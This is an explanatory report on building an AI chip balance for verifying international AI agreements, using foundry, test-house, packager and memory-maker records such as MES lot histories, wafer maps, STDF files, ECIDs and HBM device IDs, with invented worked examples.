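# Using chip factory records to verify how many AI chips were made

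## Why a chip balance needs a production figure, and how it is obtained today

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A chip balance is an account of all the AI chips in a country or in the world. It takes the stock at the start of a period, adds the chips that came in, and subtracts those that went out to get the stock expected at the end. Nobody seems to keep such an account today. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in existence, only of public estimates that are "often very uncertain".

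The people who want a chip balance mostly study how governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into checking what declared chips are doing and ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of undeclared chips. Inspectors can count the chips at declared sites, but to rule out undeclared ones they need to know how many chips should exist and compare that with the number they found. Scher and Thiergart consider searching for the buildings a weak substitute, because AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance and several modest sites can increasingly train one model together.

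The balance itself is simple arithmetic:

*closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − losses*

Losses are chips that broke, wore out or were shredded. Worldwide, imports and exports cancel, so production is the only term that adds chips. The production figure is the number of finished AI chips entered in the balance as made during the period. Inspectors then compare the closing stock from the equation with the chips they have counted, and the difference is the number missing.

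Here is an invented country that made 60,000 chips in a year, hid 10,000 of them and reported only 50,000.

| | True production figure | Understated production figure |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Production | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Imports | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Exports | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Losses | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Closing stock by the equation | 145,000 | 135,000 |
| Chips the inspectors count | 135,000 | 135,000 |
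| Missing | 10,000 | 0 |

Any error in the production figure throws the balance off by the same number of chips. An overstated figure makes an honest country look as if it is hiding chips. Later balances don't correct the error either. If the inspectors carry their count of 135,000 forward as the next opening stock, the hidden 10,000 chips stay out of the ledger.

How much error a verifier can accept in a production figure depends on how many chips a serious violation would take. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumed 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year in a rough cost calculation. Baker and colleagues later set the threshold for large-scale use at thousands of chips over several months. A production figure would therefore have to be accurate to within thousands of chips, or tens of thousands under a looser standard.

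### From wafer to die to package

Several firms are involved in making an AI chip, and each keeps its own records. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces this chain for Nvidia, which designs chips and controls their architecture and software but fabricates nothing itself. A designer's records cover orders, stock and sales, though another firm may place the manufacturing orders. Google designs its TPUs, for example, but its partner Broadcom orders them, so an auditor who searched a foundry's order book for Google's name might not find it.

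The foundry is the factory that builds the circuits, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which by common estimates has roughly 90 per cent of the world's advanced capacity. The foundry starts with wafers, which are silicon discs 12 inches across. Wafers move through the plant in numbered lots of up to 25, and factory software called the manufacturing execution system (MES) logs each lot's route. Each wafer carries a grid of rectangular circuits called dies. Before the wafer is cut, a tester probes every die and records the result for each position in a table called a wafer map. The foundry or an outside test house may do this work. A permanent number, the electronic chip ID (ECID), is usually burned into each die at this stage.

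Meanwhile, a memory maker (SK hynix, Samsung or Micron) stacks memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and keeps its own production records. A packager then mounts one or more processor dies beside the HBM stacks to make the package, the finished component that a chip balance counts. TSMC does much of this packaging itself with a process it calls CoWoS, and other packagers are separate firms called OSATs. The packager's genealogy record links each finished package to the dies and memory stacks inside it. After a final test, contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron build the packages into servers.

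Some dies fail in fabrication and others in packaging. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI hardware, puts die yield on advanced processes at 50 to 85 per cent, with large dies at the lower end. Packaging on the mature version of CoWoS succeeds 95 to 99 per cent of the time, and a failure usually destroys the die and its memory. A count of dies is therefore not a count of finished chips, though even industry leaders mix up the two. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in late 2025 of six million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting dies, and each package holds two. A balance that treated his figure as a count of packaged chips would overstate the total by three million.

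Wafer totals are also a poor guide because phones and other products take most of the wafers. Epoch estimates that in 2025 the four big American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity, but 87 per cent of its CoWoS packaging capacity and about 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value. Since AI chips make up a much larger share of packaging than of wafers, this suggests that an auditor with access to only one set of records might do better to ask for the packager's.

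### How analysts get a number now

Outsiders see almost none of these records, so they estimate production from revenue. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch divides the designer's reported revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips sold. It then dates their production eight to ten weeks before the sale and adds chips still in inventory. Separately, it estimates what the factories could have supplied. It divides TSMC's revenue from each generation of wafers by an estimated wafer price, interpolates packaging capacity between year-end figures from the trade press, and extrapolates HBM supply from memory makers' revenue and market shares. Comparing the two estimates requires yield figures, because the number of wafers needed equals the number of chips divided by (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield). If the chips implied by revenue need more wafers, packaging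 or memory than the factories could have supplied, at least one assumption is wrong. In a fair share of Epoch's simulated cases for the first quarter of 2025, the packaging needed exceeded estimated capacity.

Epoch's work is careful, and parts of it hold up well against another estimate. For the last quarter of 2025, its method gives 400,000 TSMC wafers on the 3-nanometre process, compared with about 385,000 from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. The gap was wider for the first quarter of that year, at 13 per cent. But these figures count wafers, and each further step towards a count of AI chips adds uncertainty.

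Epoch estimates 441,000 Google TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 261,000 to 628,000. It started from Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for a fiscal quarter, subtracted 40 per cent for networking equipment, and assumed that 85 per cent of the rest came from Google. It then converted the money into chips with a model of what a TPU costs to make and what Broadcom earns on it. The interval for this one designer in one quarter is 367,000 chips wide, roughly four to thirty-seven times the number that Baker took as enough for a violation. It is not unusually wide, since most of the intervals in *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch's database of the main AI chips, span about a factor of two. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon.

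Nvidia is also the only designer whose own statements allow a proper check of Epoch AI's estimates. Huang's totals up to October 2025, excluding China, are 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell packages. Epoch had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. That is close enough for economic analysis, and Epoch reasonably did not investigate the difference further. But a chip balance would have to account for it, and the Blackwell gap alone is 460,000 packages.

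The check is also less independent than it looks. Epoch AI later found a bug in its code that had set Nvidia's prices too high. The corrected model gave a higher count of H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to its original value. That adjustment is sensible when the goal is the best estimate, but it makes the estimate depend partly on Nvidia's own statement. A verifier who distrusted Nvidia could not use the estimate to test that statement.

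A chip balance must include chips that were made but not sold, which sales figures miss. Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Epoch adds these to its production model, but it had to assume when Nvidia made them, which the factories' logs presumably record. It assigned 45 per cent to the third quarter, reasoning that newer chips were displacing the H200 on the production lines by the end of the year.

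Even the best-known total has to be converted into a number of chips before it can be used in a chip balance. The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) that Epoch's database showed more than 15 million "H100 equivalents" worldwide. That unit measures computing power, and one seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100 equivalents.

### Proposals to use the factories' own data

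Baker's 2023 study of nuclear inspections ends with a sketch of what he calls AI chip accounts. States would report the existence, location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory to an international organisation, along with the machines that make the chips. Fabs, the plants where foundries work, would file production accounts, and inspectors could use methods such as instruments on the machines and monitored gates to catch under-reporting. Baker meant the sketch to show that methods with a track record in nuclear arms control could carry over to AI chips, and he labels it "not a policy suggestion".

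Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the International Atomic Energy Agency's comprehensive safeguards, which rest on declared accounts. But the early version of that system repeatedly failed to detect facilities that states had not declared. If the analogy holds for chips, good accounts would help protect against diversion from declared factories but do much less to reveal undeclared ones.

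His cost estimate assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and he warned that costs could be much higher if they cannot. Using records that the fab already keeps for its own purposes would be one way to avoid interrupting production.

Scher and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list several options. Key production sites would register with a central verifier. Firms would keep a chain of custody by documenting each transfer and period of storage as components move along the supply chain. Inspectors would visit fabs, interview staff, check that capacity matches the owner's claims and audit inventories. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspection as highly feasible within a year, though they assume political will on the scale of the American response to 9/11 and call their own assumptions very optimistic. They also think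 new chips are much easier to track than old ones, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the new ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adopts the registry and the chain of custody for a system meant to make a halt to large training runs enforceable.

One draft treaty would have monitors begin with HBM production and the fabrication of processor dies, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly. They would also watch key inputs, especially the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These stages are a good choice for a production figure because AI chips differ from everything else a foundry makes in their memory and packaging.

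All of these proposals would set up new reporting, but Naci Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that the most important record already exists. He points out that ECIDs have followed an industry standard for more than ten years and typically encode the lot, the wafer and the position of the die. TSMC needs these numbers to track yield and trace faults, so "in all likelihood" it has both the numbers and an archive of them. He wants the company to publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of that archive soon, before any dispute gives someone a reason to alter it. If he is right, the archive would help establish the opening stock, the hardest line in a first balance, because it would cover chips made before anyone was inspecting.

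The title is stronger than the evidence supports, because Cankaya infers from normal industry practice that the record exists and cites no confirmation from TSMC. The record he describes would cover only the chips that TSMC made. Nvidia lists Samsung as a foundry too, and Epoch puts TSMC's share of the most advanced capacity at 85 to 95 per cent, so a worldwide balance would also need other foundries' records.

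The case for factory records includes three independent claims. One is that the records give the total number of chips made. The equation needs only that total, but a foundry's list of dies doesn't supply it, because some dies fail testing and others are lost in packaging. Someone would have to join the foundry's data to the packager's for every firm in the chain.

Another claim is that the records identify each chip. A total could be exactly right without this, but inspectors need it to check whether a chip found in a server is on the list, and to work out which chips are missing when the balance comes up short.

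The claim that factory records show where a chip went is the weakest of the three, and Cankaya doesn't make it. He calls where chips went the harder question and leaves it to a separate system of custody records. In his example, American authorities shut down a network in December 2025 that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China using falsified shipping papers and shell companies. That is some 6,000 chips at around $25,000 each. The factory records for those chips could be accurate and still not show where they went after leaving the factory.

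## What foundries record about wafers and dies

An auditor would have to work out the number of good dies from the foundry's lot histories and wafer tests, and use the ECIDs to tell dies apart. Suppose, for example, that a foundry starts lot N7K42 with 25 wafers, each with room for 60 large processor dies.

### From bare wafer to finished wafer

Silicon manufacturers mark wafers with identifiers before the wafers reach the foundry. SEMI, a trade association for makers of chip equipment and materials, first published its M12 standard for these marks in 1988. An M12 mark is a 12-character code that both people and cameras can read, and it links the wafer to a database entry. SEMI's M13 standard uses 18 characters and adds the wafer's origin, approximate resistivity, dopant (the element that makes the silicon conduct) and crystal orientation. The two standards overlap so much that a SEMI task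 force set out to combine them. For 12-inch wafers, SEMI also has T7, a machine-readable grid of dots that a laser normally scribes on the back of the wafer.

The silicon supplier assigns the identifier, which helps an auditor because the foundry then doesn't control the whole list of wafer numbers. But the mark identifies only the silicon. The same kind of wafer could become phone processors or AI chips, and the foundry's own product codes distinguish the two.

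When the foundry releases the lot, it opens an entry in its manufacturing execution system (MES) with the lot number, the product, the number of wafers (25) and the route, which is the ordered list of process steps. The MES then logs when the lot started and finished each step and on which machine. Siemens, which sells this kind of software, says in *Single-device tracking for semiconductors* (2022) that chipmakers have historically tracked lots or carriers rather than single devices. An MES can typically link wafers to a lot and dies to a wafer.

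The machines themselves track individual wafers under another SEMI standard, E90. Under this standard, the factory system manages the information about each wafer, and the machine must supply that information over a network. SEMI's *Line Item Revision to E90-1224* describes the standard as widely adopted in fabs that use 12-inch wafers and in advanced packaging plants. SEMI's Chinese committee proposed the revision, which suggests that fabs in China use E90 too. A worldwide balance would have to include those fabs. If the foundry keeps the machines' logs long enough, an auditor could compare them with the MES and look for wafers that appear in only one of the two.

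Foundries sometimes split a lot during production. Say the engineers want to try a new etching recipe on two of the 25 wafers. They move these into a child lot, N7K42.01, and the other 23 continue under the original lot number. An auditor who then adds up the starting quantity of every lot in the MES will get 27 wafers, because the two in the child lot are also in the parent's starting quantity. Counting each wafer identifier once avoids the double counting.

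Engineers can also merge lots again after a split. Siemens points out that when wafers from one lot take different paths and then rejoin, the history may not be detailed enough to show which wafers went through which operation. This makes defects harder to trace, but it matters less for a production figure because a merge doesn't change the number of wafers. More worryingly, Siemens says in the same paper that workers sometimes carry out splits and merges outside the MES and move material to the next step by hand, which leaves a gap in the digital record. However, its example is a strip, a carrier from the packaging stage, and Siemens sells a remedy for the problem, so this is weak evidence that a highly automated wafer fab has the same gaps.

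Holds, rework and scrap are also ordinary transactions in an MES, though the big foundries don't seem to publish how they record them. A hold stops the lot until an engineer releases it. Rework sends wafers back through a step, for example to strip off a badly printed layer of light-sensitive coating and print it again. A machine can therefore complete more wafer passes than there are wafers, so step completions are a poor measure of output. Scrapping a wafer lowers the lot's wafer count, and the record usually includes a code for the reason. In the invented lot, one of the 23 wafers breaks, and the operator scraps it.

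The foundry finishes 22 wafers under the parent number and two under the child number, 24 in all. Shipment records should show where the wafers went. Foundries generally charge by the wafer, so the number shipped should match the invoices, which probably makes it one of the plant's most reliable counts.

Some wafers in the system are never meant to become products. Fabs run monitor wafers through their machines to check film thickness or contamination, and they may clean and reuse the same wafer several times. These wafers can carry marks and appear in machine logs like any others, so an auditor who counted wafer identifiers in the logs would have to use the MES product codes to exclude them.

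### Wafer test and the files it produces

During wafer test, a machine called a prober lowers fine needles onto the dies while a tester runs electrical checks. The test program then assigns each die to a bin, which is only a label at this stage because the dies are still part of the wafer. On testers made by Teradyne, according to a 2008 working paper from the engineers' association IEEE, each bin has a "soft" number and name, a "hard" number and name, and a classification as pass, fail or error. Soft bins record detailed results, such as a timing failure, and hard bins combine these into the groups that the handling equipment uses.

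The wafer map records these bins. SEMI's E142 standard (SEMI, 2024) defines the data that a map must contain, both for wafers and for the frames, strips and trays that later carry the dies. In a tutorial by the MES vendor Critical Manufacturing, the example map of a 520-die wafer includes a substrate ID for the wafer and a lot ID. An auditor can therefore link the map to the lot history if the foundry fills in both fields consistently. Sun reports in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* that the format may change soon.

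Testers also write a more detailed file, very often in the Standard Test Data Format (STDF), which Teradyne developed and much of the industry adopted. The specification *STDF V4* (2007) arranges the data by lot, wafer and die. These are the fields that matter most for a count:

| Level | Always filled in | May be blank |
|---|---|---|
| Lot | Lot ID, product | Test mode, whether the lot is a retest, test facility |
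| Wafer | Number of dies tested | Wafer ID, the fab's own wafer ID, number retested, number passed |
| Die | Hard bin, pass or fail flag, flag for a result that replaces an earlier one | Soft bin, x and y position, part ID, ECID |

Complete files would let an auditor rebuild the count of good dies from individual results. But the specification makes wafer and die records optional, so a file can include lot information and total part counts, omit individual dies, and still follow the format. Missing records are one of the most common problems with these files, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Introduction to Test Data Formats*.

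Even a filled-in field may be uninformative. Software from NI, a maker of test equipment, generates a unique wafer ID unless the prober's driver supplies one (*Customizing STDF WIR and WRR Field Values (TSM)*, 2025). By default, it also numbers dies in sequence (*Customizing STDF PRR Field Values (TSM)*, 2026). The resulting file would look complete, but its numbers would not match anything in the foundry's MES. It is unknown whether any maker of AI chips relies on these defaults, and a foundry that uses test results to improve its process has good reason not to.

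### How the counts go wrong

In the invented lot, the 22 production wafers hold 1,320 dies. On the first test, 900 pass and 420 fail. Some of the failures are false, perhaps because a needle was dirty, so the tester tries again. A working paper on bins from IEEE (2009) proposes letting an engineer set in advance the maximum number of automatic retests for a failed die. When the tester retests the 420 failed dies, 60 pass, which brings the total that passed to 960.

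The file now contains 1,740 test results for 1,320 dies. *STDF V4* handles this with a flag that marks a new result as replacing any earlier one for the same part ID or the same x and y position. An auditor should keep only the last result for each position. But the tester may have written the retest to a separate file, which the auditor would have to recognise from the lot's retest code. One suggested value for that code is a blank, which means it is unknown whether the lot had been tested before.

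The two experimental wafers are harder to classify. They hold 120 dies, of which 80 pass, and the test file lists their mode as engineering rather than production. That code only describes how the test station was running, so the auditor can't use it to determine what happened to the dies afterwards. The foundry might scrap all 80, or the designer might have them packaged as samples or even sell them. Excluding every file in engineering mode may leave real chips out of the balance, while including them all may count dies that nobody ever packaged. The auditor would need the packager's receipts to determine which dies were packaged.

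The invented lot gives these figures, with one plausible mistake for each:

| | True count | Mistaken count | Reason for the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 25 | 27 | Counting the two split-off wafers in both lots |
| Wafers finished | 24 | 22 | Overlooking the child lot |
| Dies tested | 1,440 | 1,860 | Counting 420 retests as new dies |
| Dies passed | 1,040 | 980 | Leaving out 60 dies that passed on retest |

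Some of the mistakes raise the count and others lower it, so an auditor couldn't correct for them by subtracting a fixed percentage from the total. The auditor can avoid all four if the foundry shares individual records, but they are much harder to spot if it shares only monthly sums.

Even a correct count of passing dies does not show which product each die qualified for. Designers often permanently switch off the faulty part of a die and sell it anyway. Nvidia's full H100 design, for example, has 144 of the blocks it calls streaming multiprocessors, while the version for large servers has 132 switched on and the original PCIe card has 114. An auditor who counted only flawless dies would miss most of the dies sold.

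Another working paper from IEEE (2009) describes a scheme that grades passing processors by three clock speeds and two cache sizes, then sorts the six combinations into only four hard bins. STDF always requires the hard bin, but the more detailed soft bin can be blank. If an agreement counted only chips above some level of performance, an auditor would need the soft bins and the designer's key to them.

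The number of dies recorded as good can also change after the test. A designer that launches a cheaper version of a chip may find a use for dies that had previously failed. Critical Manufacturing's tutorial explains that a user can alter the bin codes on a map, or convert them in bulk, and that the MES can automatically adjust the recorded quantity of material to match. If, months after the test, a wafer's record changes from 40 good dies to 45, the change may therefore be routine. An auditor would need the earlier version of the map to check. Critical Manufacturing's *Substrate Map* describes the storage of historical data as a setting that administrators balance against system performance, so the earlier version may no longer exist.

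Sometimes another firm tests the wafers, and the foundry's records may then end with the number of wafers it shipped. The test house holds the results, in files that may use a different wafer ID. *STDF V4* has a separate field for the wafer's ID during fabrication, which would let an auditor match the two firms' records, but that field can be blank, and so can the field for the test facility. An auditor who asked only the foundry for test files might conclude that those wafers produced no good dies.

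### The number inside each die

A wafer's mark is no longer readable once the wafer is sawn into dies, so *STDF V4* includes an ID for the frame that holds the wafer during sawing. After sawing, each die has to carry its own ID.

The standard behind the ECID, which Cankaya cites, covers a chip's test port, a handful of pins through which equipment can reach the test circuits inside. The 2013 revision, 1149.1-2013, added an instruction called ECIDCODE and a register for the chip's identification value, so that equipment can read the number and track that chip (IEEE, 2013). Both are optional, so a chip can comply fully with the standard and have no ECID. IEEE also describes use of its standards as "wholly voluntary". The standard therefore doesn't prove that any given AI chip contains the number.

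C.J. Clark, who chaired the standard's working group and also ran the test-technology firm Intellitech, told IEEE-USA InSight that most digital chips could realistically have ECIDs with grading information within five years of the standard gaining a foothold. But four years after the standard came out, Electronic Products & Technology (2017) reported that Intellitech and the memory designer Sidense were offering chip designers an easy way to add a standard ECID, so designers evidently still needed persuading to include one.

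A standards shop lists a marked-up edition of IEEE (2013) as withdrawn since March 2024, but this is little cause for concern. Siemens' *JTAG family update* explains that IEEE standards in active use are due for revision every ten years and that work on a new version is under way. The withdrawal also doesn't affect the numbers already in chips.

According to IEEE-USA InSight, an ECID usually includes the place of manufacture as well as the wafer and the die's position on it. Designers can add fields for the highest speed and temperature at which the chip qualified. The position matters most for a production figure, because no two dies can come from the same place on the same wafer. Two chips with the same complete ECID would point to a copying error or a forgery.

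According to Cankaya, the tester burns the ECID into one-time fuses during wafer test. These fuses are tiny links in the circuit that a current changes permanently. Wafer test is a sensible time to do this because the tester has electrical contact with the die and the prober has its coordinates. Whoever runs the test therefore probably writes the ECID. If that is an outside test house, the original list of ECIDs may be there and not at the foundry.

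The number of ECIDs written may differ from the number of dies that passed. A test program could burn the fuses before the main tests, in which case failed dies would have ECIDs too, or only after a die passes. Clark describes firms writing the speed and temperature data when they grade the chip, which may happen after wafer test. An auditor would have to ask for the order of steps in the test program before treating a list of ECIDs as a list of good dies.

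Public software shows what such a number looks like on some of Nvidia's chips. U-Boot (2022), an open-source program that starts up small computers, contains code for Nvidia's Tegra processors, which go into devices such as tablets. On several generations of Tegra, the code reads the manufacturing data from the fuses and joins them into a single 64-bit number. If the dies in the invented lot used the same layout, one of them might have these values:

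| Field | Bits | Possible values | Invented die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| Vendor | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Fab | 6 | 64 | 12 |
| Lot | 26 | 67,108,864 | 38,983,826 |
| Wafer | 6 | 64 | 13 |
| X position | 9 | 512 | 5 |
| Y position | 9 | 512 | 4 |

The lot field takes a little arithmetic. The fuses hold a lot code of five characters, each with 36 possible values (presumably the ten digits and 26 letters). The software starts with the first character's value, multiplies by 36, adds the next character's value, and repeats this to the end. With the digits as 0 to 9 and the letters as 10 to 35, N7K42 becomes:

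*(((23 × 36 + 7) × 36 + 20) × 36 + 4) × 36 + 2 = 38,983,826*

Five such characters allow 60,466,176 different lots, which just fit into 26 bits. Anyone with the layout can reverse the calculation and recover the lot code from the chip's number. This makes the number more useful to an auditor than a random serial number, because it identifies one lot in the MES and one position on one wafer map. The number has no room for a suffix like the child lot's .01, so after a split the auditor might have to look under the parent's number.

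The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also has a driver that reads the vendor, fab, lot, wafer and position from these fuses on most Tegra generations. It does this to add the values to the kernel's pool of random numbers, where any value that differs between devices is of some use, and not to trace chips. So at least on these chips, the foundry is not the only one that can read this information. How an inspector could read and authenticate the number on an AI chip is a harder problem, discussed later.

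Tegra processors are not the main chips in AI data centres. The most similar chip that the driver covers is the Tegra241, a server processor that Nvidia sells as Grace and often pairs with its AI chips. The driver reads the same lot, wafer and position fields on the Tegra241 as on the older chips, which suggests that Grace has the same kind of identifier. But the driver blocks ordinary reads of all but the first few bytes of the fuse area, so other software on the machine may not be able to read the identifier. Neither U-Boot nor this driver covers the H100 and its successors.

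### The evidence about TSMC

Very little of this is documented for TSMC in particular. SEMI's statement that 12-inch fabs widely use E90 is about the industry as a whole, and so is the best published evidence about chip IDs, which comes from the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering. It reports that foundries have "long used chip IDs" to track defects, improve fabrication and pass wafer-test results on to the assembly and package-test stages, but it doesn't name the foundries. It adds that nothing has required firms to link the ID on a finished package to the IDs of the dies inside. That gap matters greatly once the dies leave the wafer.

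Cankaya's argument that TSMC has a "golden record" holds only if AI chips carry individual numbers, TSMC received those numbers even when another firm ran the test, and TSMC kept them. Nvidia's AI chips probably carry numbers, since the Tegra code shows that Nvidia was having lot, wafer and position burned into much cheaper processors more than a decade ago. TSMC plausibly has the numbers, given how foundries use chip IDs, but Cankaya gives no evidence on how long TSMC keeps them. A foundry has strong reasons to keep test data while it is still improving a process and customers may return faulty chips, but those reasons weaken once a product is obsolete.

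If the ECIDs (unique chip identifiers) in AI chips are built like those in Tegra processors, verification doesn't require TSMC to have saved a list of them. Anyone with the lot numbers, the wafer maps and the designer's layout of the ECID's fields could calculate the ECID for every position on a wafer. Years of ordinary yield data could therefore serve as a register of chips, even if nobody at TSMC thinks of the data that way. The designer could hold a second copy. The Tegra layout includes a field for the fab, which suggests that the scheme is Nvidia's own and can cover more than one foundry, so Nvidia may have a list that includes chips made by other foundries.

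## What memory makers and packagers record

A foundry can give an auditor a list of good dies, but the auditor needs the packager's records to connect those dies to finished chips. For example, once a saw has cut apart wafer 13 of the invented lot N7K42, no one can see which die came from position (5, 4). The die contains an ECID, but a machine needs electrical contact to read it, and a loose die on an assembly line has no power. The packager therefore tracks the die by recording each place it moves to.

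### How a die keeps its identity

The packager sticks the wafer to a film stretched across a frame, so the dies stay in place after sawing. A placement machine then reads the ID of the wafer or frame and downloads the matching wafer map. The E142 standard defines both the map and this exchange. The machine uses the map to find a good die, picks it up and places it on a carrier. It can upload a new map when it finishes, according to PDF Solutions, which sells software for the standard.

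UTAC, a packager based in Singapore, uses a laser to engrave an identifier, such as a barcode, on each substrate (the base on which the dies sit). When a machine attaches a die, UTAC's system links the die's x and y coordinates on the wafer to its coordinates on the substrate and stores the link on dedicated servers. Machines at later steps identify the substrate and add their own data.

E142 suits this job because it describes every carrier, from a wafer to a circuit board, as a grid of positions. A map can hold device IDs and transfer data as well as the layout and bin codes, so a packager can record a move in the same format the foundry uses for test results.

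UTAC describes a single move from wafer to substrate, but an AI chip made with CoWoS needs two. The name stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". The packager first places the processor dies and HBM stacks on an interposer wafer, which wires them together. It then cuts up that wafer and mounts each piece on a package substrate. For the invented die, the links might be:

| Move | From | To |
|---|---|---|
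| Die to interposer | Wafer N7K42-13, position (5, 4) | Interposer wafer W0881, position (3, 2), place A |
| Interposer to substrate | Interposer wafer W0881, position (3, 2) | Package substrate S20417 |

An auditor who starts with the finished package has to follow both links backwards. If either link is missing, the packager's records don't connect the package to the die, though the ECID may still connect them.

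These links stay inside the packager's systems unless the packager shares them. SEMI (2019) published T23, a standard for a device ID that stays with the device from manufacturing to the final system. Firms can use this ID to send manufacturing data in either direction along the supply chain. T23 covers packages with several dies and works with ECIDs, two-dimensional barcodes (2D codes) on the package, and older methods.

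T23 sets only high-level minimum requirements, so two firms could probably both comply and still record different details. SEMI presents its traceability standards as a solution to firms' past unwillingness to share information about devices. An agreed format makes sharing easier but doesn't give a packager a reason to show its records to an arms inspector.

### What packagers keep, and for how long

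According to UTAC, someone can use the 2D code on a finished package to look up where and when the device was made, its production lot, the machines that worked on it and all its electrical measurements. Engineers commonly read the chip's internal number (ECID) electrically, which requires a working device, but the code on the outside remains readable after the chip fails. This would help an auditor account for broken chips among the losses in a chip balance.

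Amkor (2019), one of the largest OSATs, describes a similar record that includes the wafer's ID, the die's position on the wafer, the substrate and the equipment used. Barcode readers also check during assembly that each strip is in the right lot. Amkor says carmakers generally want a full report on a failed part in less than ten days, so packagers that serve them need to be able to find these records quickly.

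Amkor keeps its unit-level data for at least 15 years for automotive customers and for 5 years for commercial ones. The 5-year period would presumably apply to AI chips unless the designer negotiated a longer one. These figures are from 2019, and packagers don't seem to have published newer ones. UTAC's description doesn't specify a retention period.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring Reliability Becomes Harder In Multi-Die Assemblies*, Boyd Finlay of the analytics firm Tignis argues that plants should keep seven years of process and machine history, because a year and three months or less is too short to catch rare equipment failures. His comparison suggests that some plants delete such data quite soon. But machine data takes up far more space than a list of which die went into which package, so a plant might delete the machine data and keep the list.

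Five years is a short retention period for a first chip balance. In October 2026, a packager that deleted all records after exactly five years would have none from before October 2021. Nvidia launched the A100, the H100's predecessor, in May 2020, so more than a year of A100 records would be gone. The H100 entered full production in September 2022, so its records would start to disappear in late 2027. But TSMC packages most of these chips, and its retention period may be quite different from Amkor's.

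The foundry's data would only partly make up for the loss. With old wafer maps, an auditor could still list the dies that passed their tests, and perhaps work out their ECIDs, but couldn't tell which of those dies the packager had ruined. At a packaging yield of 95 to 99 per cent, a million packages' worth of good dies would have produced 950,000 to 990,000 chips. That range of 40,000 is wider than some proposed thresholds for a serious violation. Invoices or shipping records might narrow it, but they wouldn't identify the ruined dies.

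### The identity of a memory stack

An HBM stack contains several dies of its own. Say each stack in the invented package has twelve memory dies on top of a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. With eight stacks and two processor dies, the package contains:

*8 × (12 + 1) + 2 = 106 dies*

A packager doesn't need to track all 106 dies. It receives each memory stack as a finished component, so it can record just ten items: two processor dies and eight stacks. Details of the dies inside each stack belong in the memory maker's records.

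SK hynix, Samsung and Micron publish little about how they trace the layers. The natural method would be the one packagers use, which keeps a map of each memory wafer and stores a link for each die that a machine adds to a stack. The map matters because, as Porter (2022) explains in *Accelerate Complex Chipmaking with Single-Device Tracking*, once layers cover each other and their identifiers are out of reach, the manufacturer has to rely on a plan of what should go where and validate each step as it happens. Porter is an executive at Siemens, which sells software for this, but the physical problem he describes is real.

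The finished stack does have a number of its own. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), from the standards body for memory chips, requires a register called DEVICE_ID. These are the fields that identify a stack, with values for an invented one:

| Field | Bits | Invented stack |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 4 | 6 (SK hynix) |
| Manufacturing location | 4 | 2 |
| Year, counted from 2011 | 8 | 14 (2025) |
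| Week | 8 | 31 |
| Serial number | 34 | 5,120,417 |

The 34 bits allow about 17 billion serial numbers, and JEDEC requires a unique one for each device. An auditor should also record the manufacturer, since two manufacturers could presumably issue the same serial number. Each manufacturer chooses its own location codes, so the auditor would need a key to them. The register also gives the memory density and distinguishes an eight-layer stack from a shorter one.

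Whether the number can identify individual layers depends on how the manufacturer built the stack. JEDEC requires a global ID and an ID for each channel, to support manufacturers that need more detailed identification. A channel is an independent path to part of the memory. In JEDEC's example of a stack with four memory dies, each die has two channels to itself, so channel IDs could in principle identify all four dies. But the standard also lets manufacturers spread one channel over several dies, and then a channel ID would not correspond to a single die. The standard also uses the term "stack ID", but this is an address bit for selecting part of the memory and can't be used for tracing.

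That text is from 2015, and AI chips now use later generations of memory. Patel (2024), in *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500*, reports that every generation of HBM through HBM3 has included IEEE 1500, the test interface for reading this register, and lists a unique device ID among the things the interface can read. The number therefore seems to have been kept at least through HBM3, the generation in the H100. JEDEC released the HBM4 standard in April 2025, and StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025) reports that the new standard doubles the channels per stack from 16 to 32. An auditor would have to check the field layout again for each generation.

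JEDEC allows the DEVICE_ID instruction, which reads the number, at any time during normal operation, and the memory keeps its contents as long as the system refreshes it as usual. But the stack sits inside the package, and the chip's owner can normally reach it only through the processor, so the processor's designer decides whether to offer a command for reading the number.

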